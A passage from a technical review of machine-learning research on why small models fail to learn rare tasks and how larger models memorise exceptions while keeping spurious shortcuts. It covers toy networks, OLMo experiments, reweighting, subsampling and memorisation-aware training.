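The strength of a task's features matters as well as its frequency, so a fairly common task can be crowded out if its signal is spread over many weak features. Huang's team tested this by varying the number of features that carry 90% of a task's signal, from 2 for the most common task to 12 for the rarest. Utility still predicted the order in which tasks were learned, but frequency alone no longer did.

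The networks that Huang's team trained matched the theory closely. In the simplest check, each of 32 tasks had a single feature, and a network of width *N* learned almost exactly the *N* most common tasks. In another mixture, the rarest task made up 0.25% of the examples, and only wide networks learned it. Longer training did not help the narrow networks. When the team trained networks of six widths for a million steps, ten times the usual number, the loss on tasks they had not learned stayed near that of a network that always predicts the average.

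### Learning a rare task and forgetting it again

A narrow network learns something from a rare example, but common examples can undo it. In the two-task mixture above, a rare example moves one of the three neurons slightly towards the rare task's first feature, which has a utility of 0.08. The common examples that follow move it back, because the common-task feature competing for that neuron has a higher utility, 0.102. With a fourth neuron, the competing feature has a utility of only 0.058, so the network keeps the rare feature.

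Huang and colleagues work out how fast the forgetting happens for a single neuron that serves two tasks. Suppose a rare example has turned the neuron slightly towards the rare task. After *G* steps on the common task with step size $\eta$, the remaining share of that turn is about

$$(1-2\eta)^G\approx e^{-2\eta G}$$

With a step size of 0.01, 82% of the change a rare example makes to the neuron remains after 10 steps on common examples, and 13% remains after 100. If the next rare example comes much later than that, the neuron has almost returned to its earlier state, and the network repeatedly learns and forgets the rare examples.

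A wider network escapes the loop because it can finish the common tasks. Huang's team prove an upper limit on the size of the common tasks' combined gradient $G_F$, the push that common examples exert on the shared neurons:

$$\|G_F\|\le 2\sqrt{u_{\max}\,\delta_F}$$

Here $u_{\max}$ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features, and $\delta_F$ is the total utility of the common features that the network has not yet learned. In the two-task example, the limit is 1.20 when the network has learned only the common task's first feature, 0.46 when it has learned three, and zero when it has learned all four. Unlike the two features in the earlier model of shortcuts, these tasks have separate answers, so fully learning the common task does not reduce what the network can learn from a rare example.

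Rarity and forgetting normally go together, since a rarer task also has longer gaps between its examples. To separate them, Huang and colleagues kept the overall frequency fixed and varied only the gap. They withheld the rare task for *G* steps, then put all the missing examples into one batch. At a frequency of 0.06%, with 512 examples per batch, a 64-step gap produces a batch with about 20 rare examples, and a 1,280-step gap produces one with about 390.

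All networks learned less of the rare task when the gaps between its batches were longer, but performance fell much more steeply in narrow networks. At the longest gap, a narrow network learned part of the rare task from each batch, but its performance fell back to near zero before the next one. Wide networks retained enough from each batch to build on it. Performance on the common tasks hardly changed. Some of the harm from long gaps may come from the training procedure, which limits the size of any single step, so networks may learn less from one batch of 390 examples than from 20 batches of about 20. But that limit was the same at every width, so it doesn't readily explain why long gaps harmed narrow networks more.

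### Two invented tasks in language models

Unlike a language model, the toy network is linear and receives the name of each task. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests with OLMo, a family of language models whose training data and code are public. They trained five sizes, labelled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The labels are approximate, as the smallest model has 7 million parameters and the largest 4.7 billion. Apart from the smallest, which has fewer layers, the models differ only in width.

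They inserted tasks into this text that the models could not have encountered elsewhere. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the *comparison* task, two of these tokens are followed by one of two answer words, depending on whether the first token's number is smaller. In *modular addition*, the answer is the token whose number equals the sum of the two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, half used for training and half for testing, so a model could do well on the test pairs only by learning the hidden numbers or something equivalent.

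The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. For the comparison task, a batch contained about 4.2 million tokens. At one example per batch, a full run of 50,000 batches would show a model each training pair about ten times.

Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones, and they also answered unseen pairs. On modular addition, *grokking*, a delayed jump from memorised answers to a general rule, occurred only in the larger models and only at the higher frequencies. Huang's team see memorisation as a step towards the rule in such cases, because a model has to retain individual examples long enough to combine them. They connect this with Feldman's argument that rare cases make memorisation worthwhile.

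The benefit of size depended on how rare the comparison examples were. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of different sizes that were equally good at ordinary text were about equally good at the task, but larger models needed less data to reach the same level. At one example per batch, the smaller models' loss on the task levelled off, one model after another, while they continued to improve on ordinary text.

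A general shortage of training data is unlikely to explain the gap between small and large models. The full 210 billion tokens provide about 30,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 45 for the largest. However, all sizes began with the same learning rate, and the best rate often differs with size, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The unlimited-data claim also remains untested in these models, because every run contained a limited number of examples of the rare task.

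Huang and colleagues also repeated the gap experiment, inserting one example in every batch, 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. Short gaps gave almost identical results, but longer gaps raised the loss on the task even though the total number of examples was the same.

To look for interference, the researchers measured gradients in the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task. They computed the direction in which all 10,000 pairs together would push these neurons, and compared it with the push from each batch using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the 1B model, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 for batches with task examples. For ordinary text alone it was less than 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02, so ordinary text had almost no effect on the task direction. In the 20M model, the similarity for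 ordinary text was 0.10 ± 0.09, and this wide variation between batches obscured the signal from the task.

These figures support the idea that common text disturbs the same neurons more in a small model. They do not quite show that common text erases the task, because a positive similarity means that it pushed in the helpful direction on average. The swings in similarity are better evidence of interference than the average.

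Forgetting also depends on the training data, not only on capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn new material after pre-training. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was so full that it could not improve on Spanish without getting worse at English. Among models with the same pre-training loss, larger ones forgot less. But mixing in samples of the earlier kind of text, which the model can generate itself, reduced forgetting much more than size did. The study concerns fine-tuning rather than rare tasks in pre-training, but short gaps between rare examples may similarly refresh what a model has learned before it forgets.

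Huang and colleagues describe their explanation as incomplete. They regard it as complementary to two others, that larger models can represent more and that they can learn more from each example. They did not test models larger than 4B parameters, and they chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so models might behave differently at more extreme frequencies. They varied only frequency in the language models, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define, so the evidence that complex tasks are also crowded out comes only from the toy network.

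### Skills in order of frequency

The idea that larger models get further down a list of skills is older. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn in separate units, called *quanta*, such as a fact or a method for continuing a number sequence. A model either has a unit or lacks it, and training adds the most frequently useful units first. If each unit takes *C* parameters, a model with *P* parameters learns about the first *P*/*C* units.

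The theory explains why average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. If the frequency of the *k*-th skill is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, a model that has learned the first *n* skills lacks those needed for a share of uses proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so the avoidable loss falls as $P^{-\alpha}$, where *P* is the number of parameters. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia language models. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters removes only about 17% of the avoidable loss, because each additional skill is rarer than the last.

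They tested the idea on 500 small puzzles that appeared with different frequencies. In each puzzle, the network had to say whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even, and extra inputs indicated which puzzle it was. The networks had between 10 and 500 hidden neurons. Wider networks solved more puzzles, roughly in order from most to least frequent, and each puzzle went from unsolved to solved fairly abruptly as width increased.

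Language models fit the theory less neatly. On most tokens, Pythia's predictions improved gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend on many skills at once, but they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. Huang's model keeps the ordering, includes the strength of features, and offers a reason why a small network fails to retain a rare skill it has begun to learn.

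Independent experiments found even sharper thresholds. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed short biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text. As they increased model size from 14 to 410 million parameters, the share of biographical facts that a model could recall stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to above 60%. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times.

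Biographies made up a fifth of the training text, but each individual fact was rare. Gu and colleagues explain the result as a packing problem, in which a model uses its limited capacity wherever that reduces the loss most. Below the threshold, storing one more biography reduces the loss less than a small improvement on web text does. Their tests mostly measured recall of facts rather than generalisation, although they saw the same pattern when models had to calculate the slope of a line through two new points.

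### A rival account based on overlapping features

In Huang's toy network, *N* neurons hold *N* features. Real networks can hold many more features than neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used superposition to explain the effect of model size differently. They trained small networks to compress and recover inputs that each contained only a few of many possible features, and controlled how much the features overlapped.

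When the features overlapped little, the networks kept the most frequent ones and dropped the others, as in Huang's model. The networks with strong overlap represented all the features, and their errors came from interference between them. When a space of *m* dimensions holds many more than *m* directions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/*m*. The loss therefore fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, and the features' frequencies mattered little unless they were very unequal.

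Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. Their analysis treats each token as a feature and does not solve the toy model exactly. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in a later position paper, *Neural Scaling Universality*, that general properties of the architecture fix such exponents, while feature frequencies mainly affect the constants in front of the power law. They say this hypothesis needs more verification.

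The two accounts imply different things for rare cases. If a small model drops low-utility features, it fails completely on the tasks that need them. If it stores all features with overlap, it should be somewhat worse at everything, and probably worst on rare features, since less frequent features overlapped more in Liu's networks. Huang's toy model cannot be used to test which account is right, because a linear network with dense inputs cannot benefit from superposition.

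Average loss can't settle the question either. A task with one example in 4.2 million tokens has almost no effect on the average, so the loss could follow the 1/*m* rule whether or not a model learns the task. The OLMo and biography experiments are better evidence because they measured the rare material separately, and the small models failed almost completely on it. The accounts may also be compatible, because directions in a wider space overlap less on average, which could reduce both the errors in stored features and the interference between gradients.

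### From rare tasks to minority groups

Huang and colleagues did not test spurious features or minority groups, so applying their result to shortcuts is an inference, though a somewhat plausible one. If the background gives the right answer for 95% of bird pictures, recognising the bird improves the prediction mainly on the other 5%. Its utility beyond the shortcut is therefore low, and a network with few neurons might do better on average by using them for something else.

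But a minority group differs from a rare task in three ways. Huang's toy tasks have no features in common, and each example comes with the name of its task. A waterbird on land has the same core feature as a waterbird on water, so a network can learn that feature from the majority group. The other two differences make the minority group harder, because its images aren't marked as belonging to it and the shortcut gives a wrong answer on them instead of no answer.

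The inference also applies only to models that are small for their data. The standard networks on Waterbirds and CelebA fitted nearly all the exceptions in their training sets, so crowding out in this sense cannot explain why they failed on new ones. It is a more plausible explanation for failures in the narrowest CelebA network, which could not fit all the blond men even with reweighting, and in small language models during pre-training, where a group's typical cases may appear only once in millions of tokens. Researchers could use Huang's method to test the explanation in language models by inserting a task in which an easy cue gives the right answer for 95% of the examples, varying how often the exceptions appear, and measuring which sizes of model get new exceptions right.

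## How a large model can memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2020 that extra capacity can even make a network worse at new exceptions. When training gave the minority groups more weight, networks too small to memorise those groups had a much lower worst-group error than large ones.

### Reweighting works on small models

Sagawa's team trained ResNet10 on CelebA with reweighting, and the narrowest version misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. As they widened the network, its training error dropped to zero and its average test error fell, but its worst-group test error rose above 60%.

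The Waterbirds experiment used a simpler model. A pre-trained ResNet18 with fixed parameters turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a random layer turned that list into between 1 and 10,000 features. Training adjusted only the weights on these features. Worst-group test error was lowest with 90 features, too few to fit all the training pictures.

| Worst-group error | CelebA | Waterbirds |
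|---|---|---|
| Best small model with reweighting, training data | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Best small model with reweighting, test data | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Reweighted models with zero training error, test data | over 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Ordinary training (ERM), any size, test data | over 50% | around 44% |

Reweighting helped the small models a great deal but the large ones hardly at all. In testing, the large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had labelled every training example in those groups correctly.

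A large network could have done better by using the same rule as the small one and memorising the training examples on which that rule fails. It would then have had zero training error and roughly the small network's worst-group error. The large networks did not learn this solution, so the explanation must be how training leads to one of the many solutions that fit the training data perfectly.

These results depend on the reweighting. Pham and colleagues found that, under ordinary training, larger networks did at least as well as smaller ones on the worst group, and often better.

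### Counting the examples to memorise

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, and the spurious feature gives the wrong label only for the 50 that belong to minority groups. The core feature is noisy and gives the wrong label for about 16% of the examples in every group.

A small model can't memorise any examples, so it makes some errors whichever feature it uses. Under ERM, the shortcut is wrong on 5% of the data and the core feature on 16%, so the model uses the shortcut. Reweighting makes the majority and minority groups count equally. The shortcut is then wrong on half of the weighted data, while the core feature is still wrong on 16%, so the model uses the core feature.

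A large model can reach zero training errors by using the shortcut and memorising 50 examples, or by using the core feature and memorising about 160. Memorising an example increases the norm of the model's weights, and gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small norm, so the model ends up with the shortcut. Reweighting the examples doesn't change how many it has to memorise in either case.

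Removing majority examples changes how many examples the model has to memorise. With 50 majority and 50 minority examples, a model that uses the shortcut still has to memorise 50, but one that uses the core feature has to memorise only about 16, so the large model now does better to use the core feature.

This count is a simplification because it assumes that all the memorised examples are equally hard to memorise and that the model uses one feature or the other. Sagawa and colleagues built a linear model to make the argument exact, and it allows a fuller calculation.

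### A model with room to memorise

Each input in the linear model has a core feature, a spurious feature and *N* noise features. The label *y* and the spurious attribute *a* are both +1 or −1. In the majority groups *a* equals *y*, and in the minority groups it equals −*y*. The features follow normal distributions:

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\Big(0,\tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N}I_N\Big)$$

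The noise features carry no information about the label, but they make memorisation possible. When *N* is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the model's weights therefore changes the model's score on that example and has almost no effect on its scores for the others.

Consider the smallest-norm weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. If the core and spurious features alone give example *i* a margin of $m_i$, its noise vector has to supply the rest. When there are many examples, most of the squared norm comes from this memorisation:

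$$\|w\|^2\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\sum_i \max(0,\,1-m_i)^2$$

For the 1,000 examples above, let the core feature have a variance of 1, which makes it misleading 15.9% of the time, and let the spurious feature have no noise. In units of $1/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, a solution that uses only the spurious feature then needs a squared weight norm of at least 190 for memorisation, and one that uses only the core feature needs about 460. Combining the two features reduces this to about 137, but the combined solution relies mostly on the spurious feature and gets almost 80% of new minority examples wrong. With 50 majority and 50 minority examples, the spurious feature needs 100 and the core feature needs 46, combining them doesn't reduce the norm further, and the error is 16% in every group. In both cases, the simple count correctly predicts which feature needs the smaller norm.

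Sagawa and colleagues prove a theorem for this linear model. It requires

$$\frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{n}\ge 1-\frac{1}{2001},\quad n_{\text{min}}\ge 100,\quad \sigma_{\text{core}}^2\ge 1,\quad \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2\le\frac{1}{16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}})},\quad \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\le\frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2}$$

where $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\text{min}}$ are the numbers of majority and minority examples and *n* is their sum. If *N* is large enough, then with high probability the worst-group error is at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. Without noise features, a reweighted model has a worst-group error below 1/4 as the dataset grows. (This half of the theorem takes one minority example per 2,000 majority examples, a core variance of 1 and a noiseless spurious feature.)

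The proof first builds a solution that ignores the core feature and memorises only the minority examples. The smallest-norm solution can't have a larger norm than this one, so it can memorise at most 0.5% of the majority examples. Without the spurious feature, it would have to memorise at least 16% of them, so it must rely on that feature, which makes it fail on new minority examples.

These conditions are extreme. The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, which means at least 200,100 examples in total. By comparison, blond men make up about one in 117 training examples in CelebA. The theorem shows that the mechanism can operate, but the evidence that it does so under milder conditions comes from experiments.

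### Why reweighting loses its effect

Once a linear model has classified every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the logistic loss by scaling up all its weights. Let *t* be the scale. For large *t*, an example with margin *m* has a loss of about $e^{-tm}$. Multiplying that loss by a factor *c* gives

$$c\,e^{-tm}=e^{-t\left(m-\frac{\ln c}{t}\right)}$$

Giving an example extra weight thus has the same effect as slightly lowering its margin. Reweighting makes one waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as one landbird on land, which is equivalent to lowering the waterbird's margin by 4.1/*t*. This reduction shrinks to zero as *t* grows. In the limit, the ordinary and the reweighted model both become the *max-margin classifier*, which makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible for weights of a fixed norm.

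In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 100 points in a plane, cutting the weight of half the points in one class to a tenth. This changed the path of training at first, but the decision boundary ended up in the same place as without the reweighting.

The result is exact only for models of this type, trained indefinitely without a penalty on large weights. A penalty stops the weights from growing, so reweighting keeps some of its effect. When Sagawa's team applied a strong penalty, large reweighted models no longer reached zero training error. Their worst-group error fell and their average error rose. A small network still did best on the worst group in CelebA, but larger models did better than smaller ones in Waterbirds when the penalty was strong enough. The harm therefore seems to come from fitting the training data perfectly, which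 a strong penalty can prevent in a large model.

### What the simulations varied

To test the explanation, Sagawa and colleagues generated data in which they could change one property at a time. Each of 3,000 training examples had 100 noisy measurements of the label and 100 of the spurious attribute. By default, 90% of examples were in the majority groups, and the label measurements had 100 times the variance of the spurious ones. Even an ideal rule based on the label measurements would be wrong about 16% of the time.

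The results resembled those on real images when the researchers used the same kind of model as they had for Waterbirds. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, and the error of large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious measurements with pure noise, a large model did best on the worst group. This supports the view that large models fail because they use the spurious feature.

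Larger majorities also made large models worse relative to small ones, and when the groups were balanced, large models beat all the small ones on the worst group. This is consistent with the number of examples each feature leaves to memorise. When the majority is 90% of the data, a model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise 300 examples, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorise about 480. At 50%, relying on the shortcut leaves 1,500 to memorise.

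The researchers also varied the noise in the spurious measurements. Large models had a higher worst-group error than small ones only when the spurious measurements were at least as clean as the core ones. Cleaner spurious measurements raised the worst-group error of large models but hardly affected that of small ones. Larger models had a lower average error in all these settings, so anyone choosing by average error alone would always have picked the large model.

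### Training on 3.4% of the data

Given this count, one possible remedy, though an odd one, is to throw away most of the majority-group examples. *Subsampling* keeps a random selection from each group, equal in size to the smallest group. This leaves about 5,500 pictures on CelebA, or 3.4% of the training data, and just over 200 on Waterbirds.

| CelebA model | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
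|---|---|---|
| Small network, all data, reweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, subsampled data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data. Subsampling and reweighting balance the groups equally well in the loss, and earlier work on unbalanced data had generally found reweighting at least as good as subsampling. They have different effects in a large model because only subsampling reduces the number of examples that a model using the core feature would still have to memorise.

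The table doesn't show average error. The widest network under ERM had an average error of 4.6%, less than half that of the subsampled one, so ERM might be the better choice for a photo album. Subsampling also requires group labels, and it discards pictures that could have taught the network about rare hairstyles or lighting. Sagawa and colleagues leave open how to make use of both a large model and all the data.

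### When the core feature is never wrong

Sagawa et al.'s explanation assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. They note that the core feature might instead be reliable but harder to learn, as a bird's shape probably is compared with its background. The number of examples to memorise would then favour the core feature, because a model that used it would have none.

Bayat and colleagues studied this case. In their setup, the core feature separates the classes completely. The spurious feature agrees with the label in only 90% of training examples, but it is five times as strong, so the model learns it first. They trained the same model with and without *example-specific features*, which are random numbers with the same role as the noise vectors above. In a photograph, one such feature could be the position of a branch.

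When the model had no way to memorise individual examples, it first relied on the spurious feature and got minority examples wrong. It could correct those errors only by using the core feature, and by the end of training it classified new examples from both groups correctly. When it was able to memorise the minority examples, it did so, and its training loss fell to zero, but it failed on new minority examples.

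In the two-feature model from the discussion of easy features, with a 10% minority, the spurious part stops growing when each minority example has a weight of 0.9 in the next training step and each majority example has a weight of 0.1. The minority then supplies half of the push towards the core feature and also keeps the spurious part from growing. If the model memorises the minority examples until they have a margin of 4, their weight drops to 0.018 and their push towards the core feature becomes 50 times weaker. The spurious part can now grow again, so the majority examples soon stop pushing towards the core feature as well.

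Bayat and colleagues also prove a version of this for a linear model with a vanishing weight penalty and a growing dataset. Without example-specific features, the model's predictions on new inputs depend only on the core feature. With enough example-specific features and a strong enough spurious feature, it predicts the spurious attribute for practically every new input. The shortcut only has to be right for more than 50.1% of the training examples. In this setting, spurious features are harmful in the long run only if the model can memorise.

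### Training against held-out predictions

A network's predictions on its own training data hide the shortcut, because it has memorised the exceptions. Its predictions on examples it has never seen do not. Bayat and colleagues use this in *memorisation-aware training* (MAT). They first train two networks on separate halves of the training set, using an earlier method that exaggerates any shortcut, and collect each one's predictions on the other half. They convert these into probabilities $p_{\text{ho}}$ that reflect how often such held-out predictions are right. Then they train the main model, with scores *f*, on the loss

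$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(\operatorname{softmax}(f(x_i)+\log p_{\text{ho}}(\cdot\mid x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Suppose the held-out prediction for a waterbird on land is 90% "landbird". The main model then starts with log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2, against the correct label. For a waterbird on water, it might start with the same log-odds in favour of the correct label, which leaves it little to learn. The formula is close to the product of experts that Sanh and colleagues used with TinyBERT. TinyBERT missed the exceptions because it was small, whereas the helper model here misses them because they were not in its half of the data.

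The table gives results for ResNet-50 on images and BERT on text. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. *GroupDRO* concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss and needs group labels for the training data. ERM and MAT used group labels only to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

| Dataset | ERM, average / worst group | MAT, average / worst group | GroupDRO, worst group |
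|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 90.4% / 88.1% | 86.5% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 92.4% / 90.5% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 79.4% / 74.6% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% / 69.5% | 84.3% / 74.0% | 73.8% |

Without any group labels, MAT did about as well on Waterbirds and CelebA. But on CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 68.1%, less than a percentage point above ERM's.

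It is less clear why MAT works. Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting a model's scores changes the final solution, whereas reweighting does not. But the shift in their demonstration grows with the weights, while MAT's is fixed before training. By the argument above, the effect of a fixed shift should also fade if training continues long enough. MAT stops training when worst-group accuracy on validation data no longer improves, which may partly explain its success.

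They also estimated self-influence, the approximate memorisation score, for each Waterbirds group. The minority groups had higher scores than the majority groups under ERM, while scores under MAT were lower and more even. This fits their account, but a model that recognises the bird would have lower scores anyway, because it would get those pictures right without having trained on them.

### Hard examples that carry the spurious feature

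The discussion so far has focused on the exceptions, but Mulchandani and Kim (2025) studied the examples that support the shortcut. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, they found that a small share of these examples causes most of the model's reliance on the shortcut.

They drew a line through the middle of 100 CIFAR-10 images from one class, which made up 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. They then trained a ResNet20 and drew the same line on every test image of a different class, to see how many the network would assign to the first class. They did this with the 100 easiest images of the class and, separately, with the 100 hardest, judging difficulty by another network's error early in its training.

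When the line was added to the easiest training images, the network relied on it in the early passes through the data but later stopped, and by the end of training it misclassified almost none of the test images that carried the line. When the line was added to the hardest training images, the network misclassified almost all of those test images. Reliance on the line rose more than proportionally with the difficulty of the training images that carried it.

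Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern in photographs. They trained a network to tell men from women on CelebA pictures in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The network often mistook women with glasses for men in new pictures. Leaving the hardest 10% of the men with glasses out of training greatly reduced these mistakes, but leaving out even the easiest 97% did not help.

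This fits the count of examples that each feature leaves the model to memorise. In the example with 1,000 training examples, the core feature misleads on about 151 of the 950 majority examples, all of which the shortcut gets right. Without those 151, the core feature would leave only about 8 examples to memorise, all in the minority, against 50 for the shortcut. Removing them would therefore reverse the balance, as subsampling does by discarding 900 examples.

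Finding the right examples to prune is harder. The glasses experiment doesn't require labels for who wears glasses. Glasses are too rare to affect how hard a picture is, so pruning the hardest pictures in each class removes enough of the harmful ones. On Waterbirds, the background is so helpful that nearly all the pictures with a matching background are easy, and the hardest pictures are mostly the exceptions. Pruning those would remove the evidence against the shortcut, so Mulchandani and Kim used group labels there and pruned only within the majority groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by 5.6 and 1.7 points.

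Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DROP*, found that existing methods for pruning training examples, most of which aim to save computation, can produce highly biased classifiers. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, try to avoid needing group labels by using memorisation to decide which examples to keep.

It also matters when the examples are removed. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, trained networks on data with a rare spurious pattern, deleted the examples that contained it, and trained for another 70 passes over the remaining data. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before. Further training changes a network little if it already fits the remaining data.

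### A few sensitive neurons

If a large network memorises its exceptions, it might store them in particular places. *The Silent Majority* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for such places in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The researchers ranked the network's channels, which they call neurons, by the size of their weights or by how strongly the loss depended on them. Then they set the top one, two or three to zero and measured accuracy on the training pictures again.

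Accuracy changed by up to 12 points on the minority groups and by at most 2.2 on the majority groups. You et al. conclude that the network stores what it has memorised about minority examples in a few critical neurons, while knowledge about the majority is spread throughout the network.

The measurements are also consistent with a simpler explanation. Before the intervention, the network correctly classified only 47.8% of the training pictures of landbirds on water and 69.6% of those of waterbirds on land, so it had not memorised much of the minority. A group with accuracy near 50% probably has many pictures close to the decision boundary, where any disturbance can change how they are classified, while accuracy on the majority groups was above 97%. The groups also differ greatly in size, and 12 percentage points is 22 of the 184 landbirds on water.

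You et al. also built a training method on the idea. After ordinary training, they fine-tune the network so that its internal features resemble those of a copy with 0.01% of its neurons switched off. Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%, and the gains across two architectures and two datasets ranged from 9 to 24 points. But the gain depended heavily on the settings. Starting the fine-tuning ten passes through the data earlier cut it from 17 points to 2, and fine-tuning for 10 passes instead of 20 left the network 9 points worse than before. The method may well be useful, but these results are weak evidence that a few neurons cause the problem.

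Other evidence suggests that large networks learn the core feature as well as the shortcut. Le et al. (2025), in *Out of Spuriousity*, report that a fully trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only core features. The failure on minority groups would then come from how the whole network weights its features, and fixing it might not require learning new ones.

### When fitting an exception helps

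Feldman argues that a model should fit rare examples, but the experiments above show models that fit them and do badly. These results are compatible with his argument because the experiments compare memorisation with a different alternative than he does.

In Feldman's theory, the only alternative to fitting a rare example is to guess. For waterbirds on land, a model can do better than guess by learning to recognise waterbirds from the many pictures of them on water. It will then also be right about new waterbirds on land. Feldman's bound leaves out how fitting one example affects the features a model learns from all the others.

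The benefit of fitting an example also depends on coupling, meaning how well its right answer carries over to similar new cases. Sagawa's linear model has almost no coupling, because a memorised example's noise vector affects no other input. But in Feldman and Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-100, some memorised pictures greatly improved accuracy on similar test pictures.

Bayat and colleagues show in a small regression task that, under the same training procedure, the ability to memorise can either help a model learn the underlying function or keep it from learning it fully. The target is a smooth function of a core feature plus some label noise, and each input also contains features specific to that example. When the example-specific features were very weak, the model learned the function and used them only to fit the noise, so it still predicted well on new inputs. When they were ten times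 stronger, the model used them to fit much of the data and learned the function only partly. Without them, the model could fit the noisy labels only by distorting the function it learned, and it predicted poorly on new inputs.

A good way to test which of these is happening in a given dataset is to keep the exceptions but make them harder to memorise. Deleting them and retraining wouldn't settle it, because nothing in the remaining data would contradict the shortcut, so accuracy on new exceptions would probably fall either way. When Zhou and colleagues put a strong penalty on large weights, their networks got much worse at sums containing rare characters, so the memorised examples had been useful there. When Sagawa's team did the same to large reweighted models on CelebA and Waterbirds, worst-group error fell.

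## When size helps minority groups: training objective, pre-training and prompts

Large networks lost the benefit of reweighting, but many developers can't use reweighting anyway because their training examples have no group labels. Pham and colleagues therefore studied how model size affects performance on the worst group under ERM, which doesn't need those labels.

They varied depth and width separately in ResNet, VGG and MobileNet image networks and in BERT. They tested *pre-trained* versions of all four, already trained on a larger dataset (ImageNet for the image networks and general text for BERT), and also trained ResNet and BERT from scratch. Besides Waterbirds, MultiNLI and hair colour in CelebA, they used a second CelebA task, in which the network detects lipstick and the spurious feature is earrings.

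Larger networks did not do worse on the worst group in any of these comparisons. Pre-trained networks improved steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but stayed about the same on both CelebA tasks. Networks trained from scratch stayed about the same on every task.

Pham's team report that ResNet152 reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds by "approximately 18.39%" compared with ResNet18, but they don't say whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. If ResNet18's error were 50%, ResNet152's would be about 41% if the reduction is relative and about 32% if it is in percentage points. Either way, using group labels helped more than increasing model size. The team list a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds for their own ERM training, against 84.6% in earlier work with GroupDRO, which uses the labels. They recommend GroupDRO for developers who have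 group labels and larger pre-trained models for those who don't.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models do worse on minority groups under reweighting. Their results differ from Pham's mostly because of the small models, which reweighting helped a great deal. Large networks did badly with or without reweighting, so size looks harmful only where the small networks did well.

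Pham's comparison also covers a narrower range of capacity. Most of the networks were large enough to fit nearly all their training examples, so the results provide little evidence about networks that can't. The exception is a set of experiments that repeated Sagawa's design and varied the number of random features. In those experiments, worst-group error on Waterbirds fell as the models grew, then levelled off at around 50%.

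Pre-training probably matters because a larger network starts the new task with better features. That would also explain the difference between datasets. ImageNet includes dozens of kinds of bird, so a network that has learned ImageNet well already has many of the features it needs for Waterbirds. ImageNet has no classes for hair colour, so a larger network may not have this advantage on CelebA. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also used the same training settings for every size within a series, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

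### What pre-trained language models learn from a few exceptions

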